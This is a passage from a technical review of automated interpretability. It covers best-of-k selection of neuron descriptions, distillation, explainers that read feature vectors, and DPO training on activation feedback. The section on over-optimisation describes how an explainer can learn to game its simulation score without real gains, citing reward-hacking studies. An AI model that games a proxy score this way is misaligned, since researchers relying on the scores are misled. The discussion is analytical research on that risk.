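Choi and colleagues also varied the number of solved examples. The examples came from the 2023 project's set of 19 "neuron puzzles", whose correct descriptions are known. One example gave better descriptions than several at every value of $k$ they tried. They suspected that extra examples make the candidates more alike, but noted that this cannot explain the result at $k = 1$, where there is no selection.

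Asking the explainer to reason step by step before answering also lowered the scores. The researchers again suspected a loss of variety. None of the tests measured variety directly, so this explanation remains a guess, though a plausible one for larger values of $k$.

### How the best score grows with k

Choi and colleagues averaged the best score over 2,000 random neurons, both signs, for each $k$ up to 50. It rose steeply over the first few samples and then more and more slowly. A power law with an upper limit fitted the averages well. Such a curve has the form

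$$S(k) = S_\infty - b\,k^{-c}$$

where $S_\infty$ is the limit and $b$ and $c$ are positive constants. Each doubling of $k$ removes the same fraction of the remaining distance to the limit. The curve fitted to $k \le 25$ also predicted the averages from 26 to 50, so a researcher can measure small values of $k$ on a sample of neurons and forecast what a larger budget would buy.

Part of the growth is an artefact, because each winning description is scored on the same 25 excerpts used to select it. The highest of $k$ scores would rise with $k$ even if all the descriptions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance. Choi and colleagues rescored the winning descriptions on new text only for the 100 neurons in their comparison with a human writer.

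They gave cost as the reason. Scoring the best descriptions of all neurons on the last third of the corpus would have taken 116 GPU hours. At the rate they paid for the rest of the scoring, this would have cost about $200, or 1% of the project's bill.

### Distillation in two rounds

For the first round, GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 descriptions for each sign of 2,000 random neurons, or 200,000 in total. Choi and colleagues kept the best description for each sign of each neuron, which left 4,000, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini in a single pass over these. The input was 10 to 20 exemplars in the usual format, without a solved example, and the target output was the selected description.

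For the published database, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 descriptions for each sign of each neuron, and the simulator again picked the best one. In the second round, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write the database descriptions of 8,000 random neurons.

They then compared the three explainers on neurons that neither round had used for training. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored higher than the original at equal $k$, and the original would need about 150 samples to match its score at 50. The figure of 150 is probably an extrapolation, since the reported check of the fitted curve stops at 50. The fine-tuned Llama scored higher still, but by a much smaller margin. The database still uses GPT-4o-mini's descriptions, because getting them through OpenAI's interface was faster than running Llama on the team's own processors.

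A threefold saving in samples is useful but well below what perfect distillation would give. An explainer that had fully learned to write best-of-50 descriptions would match the original's best of 50 with one sample, and its own best of 50 would match the original's best of 2,500. The real saving is probably smaller because only some of what makes a description score highest applies to other neurons. An explainer can learn how specific to be or how to phrase a pattern of word fragments, but it still has to find the pattern for each new neuron. Some training descriptions also scored highest by luck, so the explainer has nothing to learn from them.

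The fitted curves of the fine-tuned explainers also have higher upper limits than those of the models whose descriptions they learned from. These limits are best read as predictions for realistic numbers of samples. A language model gives some probability to almost any short text, so with unlimited samples each explainer would eventually write the best possible description, and in theory they would all reach the same limit.

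Choi and colleagues measured Llama's small gain in the second round with a simulator they had fine-tuned from the same Llama model. The two models may therefore use words in similar ways, so some of the gain could come from Llama's wording suiting this simulator.

### What it cost

Generating the 23 million candidate descriptions with GPT-4o-mini cost $15,951. This took 50.8 billion input tokens and 595 million output tokens, or about 2,200 and 26 per description. Simulation cost another $5,174, bringing the total to $21,125, or about $0.046 for each of the 458,752 neurons, with both signs included. The total excludes fine-tuning and the search for exemplars.

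Having the explainer read exemplars accounted for three quarters of the cost. With the fine-tuned simulator, scoring all the candidates cost only a third as much as writing them. Distillation reduces both costs because it lowers $k$. If the factor of three also holds at 25 samples, the original GPT-4o-mini would have needed 75 descriptions per sign, and simulation alone would have cost about $15,500.

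### Optimisation without a reward in the loss

The fine-tuning in step 6 is ordinary supervised learning. For exemplars $E_i$ and winning description $h_i^*$, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(h_i^* \mid E_i)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the explainer with weights $\theta$ assigns to the description. The simulation score appears nowhere in this formula. The procedure still optimises the explainer against the score, because the score decided which descriptions are in the sum.

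This method is close to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. A basic reinforcement-learning step would sample $k$ descriptions, give each a reward $w_j$, and update the weights in the direction $\sum_j w_j \nabla \log p_\theta(h_j \mid E)$. If the winner gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, this is the same direction as fine-tuning on the winner. In the first round, the match is nearly exact at the start of training because GPT-4o-mini wrote the candidates itself, though with a solved example in its prompt. In the second round, by contrast, Llama learned from another model's selected outputs.

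If no scores are tied, best-of-$k$ selection multiplies the probability of a description by $k u^{k-1}$, where $u$ is the probability that another description sampled from the explainer for the same neuron scores lower. With $k = 25$, the highest-scoring description the explainer can write becomes 25 times as likely, while one with a median score becomes less than two millionths as likely as before.

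The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, turns this into a single number. It is the average of $\log(k u^{k-1})$ over the selected descriptions. The average of $\log u$ over those is $-1/k$, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log k - \frac{k-1}{k}$$

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses this formula to measure the degree of optimisation. It gives 2.26 for $k = 25$, 2.93 for $k = 50$ and 4.02 for $k = 150$. The formula does not depend on the scoring method, so at a given $k$ the degree of optimisation is the same for a good score and a bad one.

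*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied what happens when outputs are optimised for a proxy, a score that stands in for what people want. It compared best-of-n selection with reinforcement learning, using a second, "gold" score to represent true quality. The relationship between proxy and gold scores was similar for both methods, but reinforcement learning needed a larger KL divergence both to improve the outputs and to over-optimise them, meaning to raise the proxy score without a matching gain in the gold score. An explainer can therefore learn to game its score even without reinforcement learning. The same problem can arise without any training, when a score is used only to select among finished samples, as *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses.

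Distillation on the best samples is a common baseline in other areas. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the best of 16 answers to each mathematics problem. This improved its best-of-N accuracy, but reinforcement learning that accounted for the later selection step did better. Choi and colleagues did not compare distillation with reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether reinforcement learning would also do better for descriptions.

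### The comparison with a human writer

No gold score exists for neuron descriptions, so Choi and colleagues had a human expert write descriptions for comparison. Four experts first described a few random neurons each. The expert whose descriptions consistently scored highest, who was also an author of the report, then described 100 more neurons, drawn at random from all layers, with the sign of the activations chosen at random.

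The writer saw the same exemplars as the explainer but not the explainer's descriptions. The writer could run the simulator and revise each description to raise its score. On average, the writer wrote and scored 3.01 descriptions per neuron. The work took six hours, or 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that speed, covering both signs of every neuron in Llama would take about 55,000 hours.

The machine-written descriptions came from the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini with $k = 25$. For both sets of descriptions, Choi and colleagues picked the one that scored best on the selection excerpts and scored it again on 25 fresh excerpts.

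| Simulator | Automated | Human | Automated scored higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 neurons | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Prompted Llama-3.1-70B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 neurons | 0.02 |

In 2023 GPT-4's descriptions had scored below those of human contractors, so automated descriptions had now overtaken human ones on this measure. The scores are weak evidence of which description a reader would find more accurate, because nobody judged that. For example, one neuron responds to text about reinforcement learning. The automated description, "technical terms related to reinforcement learning", scored 0.83. The human description named the same topic, added a list of typical words such as "policy" and "converge", and scored 0.74. A reader would accept either, yet their scores differ by more than the average gap between automated and human descriptions.

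The human baseline was also optimised, first by choosing the highest-scoring of four writers and then at each revision. The machine had 25 attempts per neuron and the human writer had about three, so the table does not show whether the difference in scores comes from better writing or more attempts.

The comparison bears on one kind of over-optimisation, in which a description fits accidents of the excerpts used to select it. Scores on the two sets of excerpts differed by 0.04 on average, and the scores on fresh text were often lower. Both sets come from parts of the corpus built in the same way, so selection is the most likely cause of any systematic drop. The difference is small next to the average score of 0.61, which suggests that 25 candidates are too few to overfit 25 excerpts badly. Selection has probably also made the validation scores published for the whole database a little too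 high.

The second simulator is the better test of whether a description exploits quirks of the first. Fresh text can't test this, because the same simulator scores both sets of excerpts. With the second simulator, the machine's lead shrank from 0.06 to 0.04 and became less certain, as expected if it partly depended on the first, fine-tuned simulator. But the second simulator, which is prompted, gives lower scores to everything. As a share of the human average, the lead was about 11% with the first simulator and 12% with the second. Because these percentages come from averages rounded to two decimals, they give no clear sign that the lead shrank relative to the human average.

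The lead therefore seems to hold with a different simulator. However, the 70-billion-parameter model belongs to the same Llama 3.1 family as the fine-tuned simulator, so the two may share some tendencies. Only a human reader or a test on the subject model itself could rule that out.

Choi and colleagues also found that, under both simulators, neurons with high-scoring human descriptions tended to have high-scoring automated ones. They took this as a good sign that people and the simulator agree about which neurons are hard to describe, but stressed that it does not guarantee the simulator matches human preferences.

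### What later systems changed

Transluce, the research lab where Choi and colleagues worked, released the Llama explainer and simulator as open weights in October 2024, and researchers still use them and the database. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) used the lab's platform to study which neurons are active when the model answers 54 moral questions. They counted a neuron as related to ethics if its description matched a fixed rule, and about 5% of the neurons they listed did. They did not check individual descriptions on their prompts, so any errors in the 2024 descriptions carry over into that count.

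*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two Llama models to describe groups of neurons that contributed to a particular answer. Instead of activations, it shows the explainer how much each input token contributed to a group's activation, and it keeps the best of 20 descriptions. An expert also described eight groups from the model's computation of the capital of the state containing Dallas. On the input tokens, the expert's descriptions scored 0.779 on average and the automated ones 0.774, and each scored higher on four groups. ADAG also describes each group's effect on the model's next word, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as both explainer and simulator. On this task, the automated descriptions averaged 0.812 and the expert's 0.648. Eight groups are too few to establish much, but the lead that automated descriptions had over human ones in 2024 did not reappear on the inputs, where ADAG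 used the 2024 models.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, object that best-of-k does not feed scores back to the explainer as it writes. Their system shows GPT-4o a neuron's earlier descriptions with their scores and asks for eight better ones in each of up to five rounds. It also splits a polysemantic neuron's description into one for each pattern and refines each separately. Refinement raised the average score by roughly 0.05 to 0.10 over the same system before refinement in three subject models, and the gains levelled off after about five rounds. Five rounds of eight produce up to 40 scored candidates, so a fair comparison would be with the best of 40 independent samples. Liu and colleagues do not report that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the feedback and how much from having more candidates.

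Another variation filters units instead of descriptions. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains models to answer questions about internal states. In a side experiment, it generated one description for each of 20,000 features per autoencoder and kept the descriptions with a detection score above 80%, about 15,000 per layer. Training on them made the model much better at describing features, but it did not outperform the GPT-5 mini baseline, and the final model was trained without this data. A fixed threshold removes the features that are hard to describe, so the model is never trained on them. Best-of-k keeps a training example for every neuron, even when the best description is poor.

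He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, criticise earlier work for using scores only to grade or filter descriptions. They instead train on pairs of better and worse descriptions with direct preference optimization (DPO). The criticism applies more to best-of-k used alone than to the 2024 system, which trained the explainer on the selected descriptions. Distillation does, however, discard the information in the rejected descriptions. For L31/N8883, the explainer would train on the list of word fragments but not on the fact that the guess about stability scored 0.08.

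In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) also used supervised training on selected descriptions, but gave the explainer the feature's direction as a vector instead of the exemplars. On features held out from training, two versions of their Llama-3.1-8B explainer averaged simulation scores of 0.451 and 0.456. The existing descriptions of those features, which came from the same source as the training targets, averaged 0.433. The distilled Llama of 2024 also outscored the model it learned from. A student model can outscore its teacher when the teacher's mistakes vary from one feature to the next, because the student then mostly learns what the good descriptions have in common.

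## Explainers that read a feature's vector instead of its examples

Reading example texts accounted for most of the cost of the 2024 Llama database, and finding them meant first running the subject model over billions of tokens. Each new autoencoder requires this work again. But a feature's direction $d_i$ is available as soon as the autoencoder has finished training. In November 2025, Li and colleagues trained language models to write a description from this direction alone, and Meng, Guo and colleagues did the same in *SAEVerbalizer* in August 2026.

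### Putting a vector into a prompt

In Llama-3.1-8B, the internal state at each token is a list of 4,096 numbers. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model looks up in a table, and each layer adds to it. A feature's direction, which helps reconstruct this state, also has 4,096 numbers, so it can be used in place of a token's vector.

Li and colleagues insert the feature's vector at the explainer's embedding layer. One of their prompts asks what a feature means at a given layer, with the vector in place of a word in the question. In early experiments they also tried vectors from other parts of the subject model, but the explainers struggled to describe those. They suspect that a vector has to be inserted at the same kind of location it came from.

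*Activation Oracles* adds the vector later, after the explainer's second layer. The prompt contains a question mark as a placeholder for each vector, and the internal state $h$ at that position becomes

$$h' = h + \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}\, v$$

where $v$ is the vector and the double bars denote length. The fraction rescales $v$ to the length of the state already there. If $h$ has length 60 and $v$ has length 1, the procedure multiplies $v$ by 60 before adding it. Without this step, a short vector would barely register next to $h$ and a very long one would drown it out.

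Activation Oracles first tried overwriting the placeholder's state with the vector, as the earlier method LatentQA did. During training, the states at the placeholder positions grew to 100,000 times their normal length by the second layer. Adding the vector instead solved the problem. The choice of injection layer mattered less. Injecting after the first layer lowered results by 1 to 11% in a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and in two smaller models the training loss was the same either way.

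Meng and colleagues inject the direction much deeper, at the layer whose states the autoencoder was trained to reconstruct. They add it at the last four tokens of a fixed prompt, scaled to a fifth of the average length of the states there. Results were about the same at scales from a tenth of that length to the full length, but collapsed at a hundredth. The researchers fine-tune only the layers after the injection point, which preserves the earlier layers and therefore the space in which the directions have meaning.

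*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) recommends injecting vectors at greater magnitude and using vectors from several layers. It also warns that such explainers are hard to evaluate because a model given the internal state from one passage may reconstruct the passage and answer from the text, without reading anything else in the state. An explainer can't do this with a feature's direction, which comes from no particular passage, but it could recall the description of a similar feature from its training data.

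The direction $d_i$ also lacks information about when a feature activates, which depends on the encoder's weights and offset. It determines only what an active feature contributes to the rebuilt state. Li and colleagues define a feature's activation as the inner product of the state and the direction, which uses the direction for both roles. If a feature's encoder weights point in a different direction from $d_i$, the explainer's description of what activates the feature is a guess based on what it contributes.

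### When the explainer and the subject model differ

If the explainer is a different model from the subject, the vector may be the wrong length for it. Llama-3.1-70B has states of 8,192 numbers, twice as many as Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues therefore multiply the vector by a matrix $\Pi_\ell$ that converts it from the length of the subject model's states to that of the explainer's. They train a separate matrix for each layer $\ell$, together with the explainer's other weights.

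Equal width would not be enough, because nothing in separate training makes two models use the same direction for the same thing. Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model, also has states of 4,096 numbers according to the paper's appendix, and it still needed a projection.

A randomly initialised projection has to learn the whole mapping from the descriptions. Li and colleagues also tried pre-training the projection by running both models on the same web text and adjusting it to approximate the large model's states from the small model's. Llama-3.1-70B did 14% better at describing features with the pre-trained projection.

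Meng and colleagues train a similar adapter, $A(x) = Wx + b$, on ordinary text, but leave the explainer alone. A direction is something one adds to a state, so they work out how the adapter's output changes when its input changes by $v$:

$$A(h + v) - A(h) = Wv$$

The offset $b$ cancels, and $Wv$ is the vector they inject. In this way one explainer can describe features of several subject models.

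### Models describing their own features

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as the subject model, with about 131,000 features per layer. They fine-tuned five explainers, including Llama-3.1-8B itself, on features paired with descriptions. For testing, they held out 50 features from each of 31 layers, or 1,550 in total. The remaining layer had no features on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features with automatically written descriptions.

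Li and colleagues' formula defines the training target for a feature as the description whose simulated activations correlate best with the real ones, which would be best-of-k selection. But they downloaded their descriptions from Neuronpedia, where a language model had written them from top-activating texts, so the training data may fall well short of that definition.

They graded each new description in two ways. First, GPT-4.1-mini rated its similarity to the Neuronpedia description on a five-step scale from 0 to 1. A person who compared 100 pairs of outputs agreed exactly with GPT-4.1-mini's preference in 64 cases and had the opposite preference in 3. Second, they computed each description's simulation score, which does not use the Neuronpedia description.

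The trained Llama-3.1-8B beat two baselines on each measure. A nearest-neighbour method found the training feature with the most similar direction and copied its description. SelfIE put the vector in place of a word in the prompt of a model not trained for this task, asked what the word meant, and took the best of five attempts at different strengths. Because the trained model beat the nearest-neighbour method, it was doing more than recalling the closest training example.

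Llama-3.1-8B also beat Qwen3-8B and, on most measures, the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. Li and colleagues use the term "privileged access" for their finding that a model trained to explain its own internal computations does so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. The advantage was largest when training data was scarce. With 1,024 training features per layer, under 1% of the total, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% and 80% of its final results on the two measures for held-out features. Qwen3-8B reached 35% and 24% of its own final results, which were lower.

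"Privileged" may be too strong a word here, because Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture, explained features about as well as the subject model itself. Li and colleagues found that explainers generally did better the more their internal states resembled the subject model's. On the texts that most activate a feature, Llama-3-8B's states had a correlation of 0.94 with the feature's activation pattern, while Qwen3-8B's had a correlation of about zero. An explainer whose states resemble the subject's can read the vector immediately, while Qwen first has to learn to translate it. The gain from pre-training the projection also supports this explanation.

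Repeating the experiment with Google's Gemma-2-9B as the subject model complicates the claim further. The best explainer was its instruction-tuned version, a close relative with better language skills, which averaged 57% from the judge. Gemma-2-9B averaged 43% when describing its own features, compared with 34% for Llama-3.1-8B and 24% for the untrained baseline.

Li and colleagues also trained models to predict the results of interventions, using measured results as the correct answers instead of another model's descriptions. They replaced the internal state at one token of a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" with the state from a sentence about Rome, and the explainer had to predict whether the output would change, and to what.

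| Subject model | Explained by itself | Explained by itself, without the vector | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 59.9% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 45.2% | 41.7% |

The percentages are exact matches with the measured outcome. Both models did best on themselves. Even without the vector (middle column), each model outperformed the other model, which had it. Most of the advantage must therefore come from the model's ability to predict how it would answer a given question, with only 3 or 4 points from reading its internal state.

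### Scoring above the reference descriptions

The best version of the trained explainer slightly outscored the Neuronpedia descriptions, with an average simulation score of 0.456 against 0.433.

The references were flawed. Li and colleagues read 100 of the explainer's outputs that the judge had given the lowest possible rating. They attributed roughly 44 of these ratings to a vague or wrong reference and 11 to an error by the judge. Another 18 concerned features that activate too rarely to describe with confidence, and the remaining 27 or so were real mistakes by the explainer. In one case, the feature activates on phrases such as "rather than", and the explainer described it as "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts". The judge counted this as a failure because Neuronpedia had described the feature as technical terms related to computational processes.

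The two measures can therefore disagree when an explanation is better than its reference, because the judge penalises the improvement while the simulation score can reward it. But these 100 cases come from the explanations the judge scored lowest, so they are little evidence of how often the references are wrong overall.

The higher score is unlikely to come from gaming the simulator, because the training gave the explainer no information about the score. The reference descriptions were taken from Neuronpedia as they were, not selected as the highest-scoring of k candidates, so the simulator's quirks probably had little influence on them. The explainer may still have learned a typical style of description that suits a simulator better than the odder wordings in its training data.

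The gain is also small. When squared, the averages correspond to roughly 19% of the variation in activations for the references and 21% for the explainer, so both leave most of a typical feature's behaviour unpredicted.

### SAEVerbalizer: filtering the descriptions first

Meng and colleagues checked the Neuronpedia descriptions before training on them. They read the top-activating texts of 200 random features from one layer of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of these features, the texts shared no coherent pattern. The descriptions were accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate description. This figure is for a single autoencoder, not the one Li and colleagues used, but it suggests how poor a training set of unfiltered descriptions can be.

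They therefore used a language model, Qwen3-30B, to filter the data in two stages. They gave it up to twelve texts per feature, with the most active token marked in each. It rated from 1 to 5 how consistent the marked tokens were and how specific the description was, and judged whether the description fitted each text. A feature entered the training set only if its ratings were at least 4 in the second stage and its description fitted at least seven of eight texts. They also instructed the model to give lower ratings to descriptions that were comma-separated lists of unrelated things.

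Pass rates varied a lot between layers. At layer 16 of the 27-billion-parameter model, the team drew 48,000 training pairs and 2,200 test features from the features that passed, so at least 19% of the 262,000 features must have passed. At layer 31, where they had done the manual check, too few passed for a training set of 24,000, so the pass rate was at most about 10%.

Training minimised the same loss as Choi and colleagues' distillation. The input was the injected direction instead of exemplars, and the target was the filtered description. The largest run took about two hours on four GPUs.

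Meng and colleagues tested the explainers on features outside the training set. They measured reference agreement, the share of cases in which Qwen3-30B judged the new description and the Neuronpedia one to be about the same thing. Each autoencoder had three test sets. The first contained 1,000 features that had passed the training standard, and the second contained 1,000 that had passed a stricter standard with ratings of 5. The third contained 200 features that had passed the stricter standard and come early in the autoencoder's numbering. The autoencoder's training prioritizes low-numbered features, which tend to be easier to describe.

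| Model and layer | Training pairs | Training standard | Strict standard | Strict, low-numbered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 7 | 12,000 | 19.6% | 14.6% | 33.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 9 | 12,000 | 32.9% | 35.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 16 | 12,000 | 48.1% | 49.2% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 53 | 12,000 | 24.5% | 20.2% | 46.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 16 | 48,000 | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |

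Results were better for larger models and at earlier layers. When the vector is injected late, fewer layers remain to turn it into words, and fewer can be trained because the layers before the injection are frozen. But each row uses a different autoencoder, so some of the differences may come from the features. Before training, the 27-billion-parameter model agreed with the references in 1 to 3% of cases. The first 1,500 training pairs raised this to 36% on the training-standard set, and the next 46,500 added 16 percentage points.

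The judge was told to accept descriptions that were broader or narrower than the reference, or strongly associated with it, so agreement does not mean a precise match. The test sets also contain only features that passed the filter. A random feature from layer 31 would most likely have no coherent pattern, and the explainer would describe it anyway. Meng and colleagues ran each configuration only once and did not compute simulation scores.

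The skill carried over to new features. Without further training, the explainer trained on the 262,000-feature autoencoder agreed with the references in 64% of cases on a smaller autoencoder for the same layer. The test features differ, so this doesn't mean that it did better on the smaller autoencoder. Two autoencoders for one layer may also learn many of the same directions, and a nearest-neighbour baseline like the one Li and colleagues used would have shown how much of the result comes from recalling similar training features.

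Transfer between models was more mixed. With an adapter, the 27-billion-parameter explainer described the smallest Gemma's features as well as or slightly better than that model's own explainer, which had trained on 24,000 pairs (17.4% against 14.7% on the strict set). It did worse than the 4-billion-parameter model's own explainer on that model's features, at 32.1% against 39.4%. The smallest model had no advantage over the larger one in explaining its own features, which is some evidence against a strong version of privileged access, but it was a weak explainer to begin with.

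Some individual cases suggest that the explainer does more than look up stored descriptions. When Meng and colleagues injected the directions for "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts" together, the explainer wrote "love of coffee", which a model that only looked up descriptions should not produce. They picked the examples by hand. Reversing a direction did not give the opposite concept. For example, reversing a feature for "lessons learned" gave "lesson plan".

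Meng and colleagues present their method as a way to avoid "superficial" descriptions that summarise what the activating texts have in common. Their explainer reads the feature's direction instead of those texts, but it was trained on descriptions of that kind. The November 2025 result suggests that it can average out their random errors, but training on them can't teach it to include something they consistently miss, such as what a feature does to the model's output. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the explainer may inherit errors from these descriptions.

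### Imitation and reward

These explainers all learned to imitate existing text, and none was rewarded for accuracy. They differ in how that text was chosen.

| Explainer | Input | What it imitates | Role of a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Exemplars | The best of many sampled descriptions | Simulation score picks the targets |
| Li and colleagues | Vector | Neuronpedia descriptions | Used in testing only |
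| Meng and colleagues | Vector | Filtered Neuronpedia descriptions | A judge's ratings filter the targets |
| *Activation Oracles* | Vectors | Answers to questions about a text | None in training |

SAEExplainer and natural language autoencoders both use scores in training. SAEExplainer learns from pairs of better and worse descriptions, while natural language autoencoders reward a description if a second model can rebuild the internal state it describes.

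One SAEVerbalizer example shows a weakness of training an explainer to imitate existing descriptions. A feature of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma activates most strongly on the word "forever", whatever the topic. Neuronpedia describes it as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained explainer wrote "forever". If this feature had been in the training set, the loss would have pushed the explainer towards Neuronpedia's vaguer description. A reward computed from the feature's activations would probably have been higher for "forever", because a simulator could use that word to predict where the feature activates.

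## Preference training on activation feedback

An explainer trained by imitation gets no feedback from the feature it describes. In June 2026, He and colleagues added this feedback in SAEExplainer. Their explainer writes several descriptions of a feature, and a second model writes short texts based on each one. They rank the descriptions using the feature's actual activations on those texts, then train the explainer on pairs of better and worse descriptions with direct preference optimization (DPO).

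### Learning from pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from the usual goal of reinforcement learning. A model $\pi$ should write outputs $y$ that earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$, without moving far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the same model before this training:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

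For an explainer, $x$ is the prompt with the feature's vector in it and $y$ is a description. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference model. The model that solves this problem exactly is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

It multiplies the reference probability of each output by a factor that grows with the reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

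$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output, which is far too many to compute. DPO gets rid of it with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of choices between two options. In that model, a judge prefers the winner $y_w$ to the loser $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference between the rewards counts. Since $\log Z(x)$ is the same for both outputs, it cancels, and what remains is a loss that contains only model probabilities. To write it compactly, let

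$$g_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

This is the logarithm of how much likelier an output has become since training began. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, g_\theta(y_w) - \beta\, g_\theta(y_l)\big)\big]$$

Before the first step the model equals the reference, so both terms are 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in SAEExplainer's first round, the preference probability in the loss reaches 90% only once the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's has grown by a factor of $e^{22}$, or about 3.5 billion. This factor applies to the probability of a whole description, so for descriptions of 20 tokens it amounts to a threefold gain per token.

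The formula has no KL term, but according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the loss enforces that constraint implicitly through the reference model. Each pair is weighted by $\sigma$ of the loser's term minus the winner's. This weight starts at one half and shrinks as the model learns to favour the winner. When Rafailov and colleagues left it out, training could make the model degenerate. With it, DPO matched or beat the usual reinforcement-learning method on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

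DPO does not account for how far apart the two scores are, so a pair with scores of 60 and 20 counts as much as a pair with scores of 60 and 59.

### Scoring a description by the texts it produces

SAEExplainer chooses the preferred description using a generation score. A model reads each description and writes new texts to fit it. The researchers then run these texts through the subject model and record how strongly the real feature activates. Unlike a simulation score, this method has no simulator whose biases an explainer could exploit, but the model that writes the texts can introduce errors of its own.

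Simulation and generation scores also detect different mistakes. EleutherAI discusses a feature that activates on "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The description "the word *stop*" is too broad, yet its simulation score can be high because few evaluation texts contain "stop" in other contexts. Its generation score should be lower, since some of the texts written from it will be about bus stops. The description "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow, but every text written from it will activate the feature, so it gets a perfect generation score even though it omits "won't". A generation score therefore measures whether texts written from a description activate the feature, but gives little information about how many of the feature's activations the description covers.

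In *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) used an early version of activation feedback to choose between candidate descriptions. They had GPT-3 write five descriptions from the three-word phrases that most activated a unit, then 20 sentences per description, half related to it and half not. The score was the difference between the unit's average responses to the two halves, in standard deviations, and they kept the description with the highest score.

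Their main test used 54 artificial units, each built to respond to a known concept such as sports, so they could check whether a description was right. Selection by generation score found the right concept for 88% of the units, against 75% for a version without the scoring step. When they added noise to the responses, these figures fell to 68% and 46%. This is unusually direct evidence that selecting descriptions by score makes them more accurate, although the concepts were simpler than those of many real features.

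EleutherAI later had a model write ten texts from each description and counted how many activated the feature. A significant fraction of 300 descriptions of GPT-2 features failed to produce activating texts. The descriptions may have missed some necessary context, or the writing model may have been too weak to use them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, from the same group, suggested that scores could be used as feedback to train explainers.

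### SAGE: revision by experiment

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of feedback without training anything. The system gives GPT-5 a feature's ten top exemplars and asks for four competing descriptions. For each one, GPT-5 writes a test text, the system measures the feature's activation on it, and GPT-5 then accepts the description, rejects it, rewrites it, or keeps it and tries a different text. When every description has been accepted or rejected, or the turns run out, GPT-5 combines the accepted ones, so a feature with several meanings can keep several descriptions.

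One feature of Qwen3-4B had a Neuronpedia description about English negative contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", measured no activation on either, and narrowed the description to "can't".

Han and colleagues introduced two measures, and He and colleagues later adopted the first. Generative accuracy is the share of $N$ texts written from a description that activate the feature at more than half its known maximum:

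$$\text{generative accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\max_{t \in s_k} f(t) > \tfrac{1}{2} f_{\max}\right]$$

Here $s_k$ is the $k$-th text, $f(t)$ is the feature's activation at token $t$, and $f_{\max}$ is the highest activation in the ten exemplars. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score on held-out texts.

SAGE's descriptions had higher generative accuracy than GPT-5 descriptions from Neuronpedia at all twelve layers tested, four in each of three models. The average gain was 0.28, and the largest was from 0.12 to 0.67. Predictive accuracy rose by only 0.07 on average and did not change at one layer. SAGE gained more on generative accuracy, which tests descriptions by writing texts, as SAGE itself does. The sample was also small, at 10 features per layer.

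SAGE has to repeat its experiments for every feature, using roughly 26,000 to 32,000 tokens per turn. Training moves this computation up front, and the explainer then writes each description in one attempt.

### How SAEExplainer builds its pairs

The explainer is the instruction-tuned version of the subject model. It takes the feature's direction as input, injected after the explainer's second layer as in Activation Oracles. He et al. first fine-tuned it on Neuronpedia's default descriptions, which GPT-4o-mini wrote. This warm-up trains the model to interpret the vector and respond with a description.

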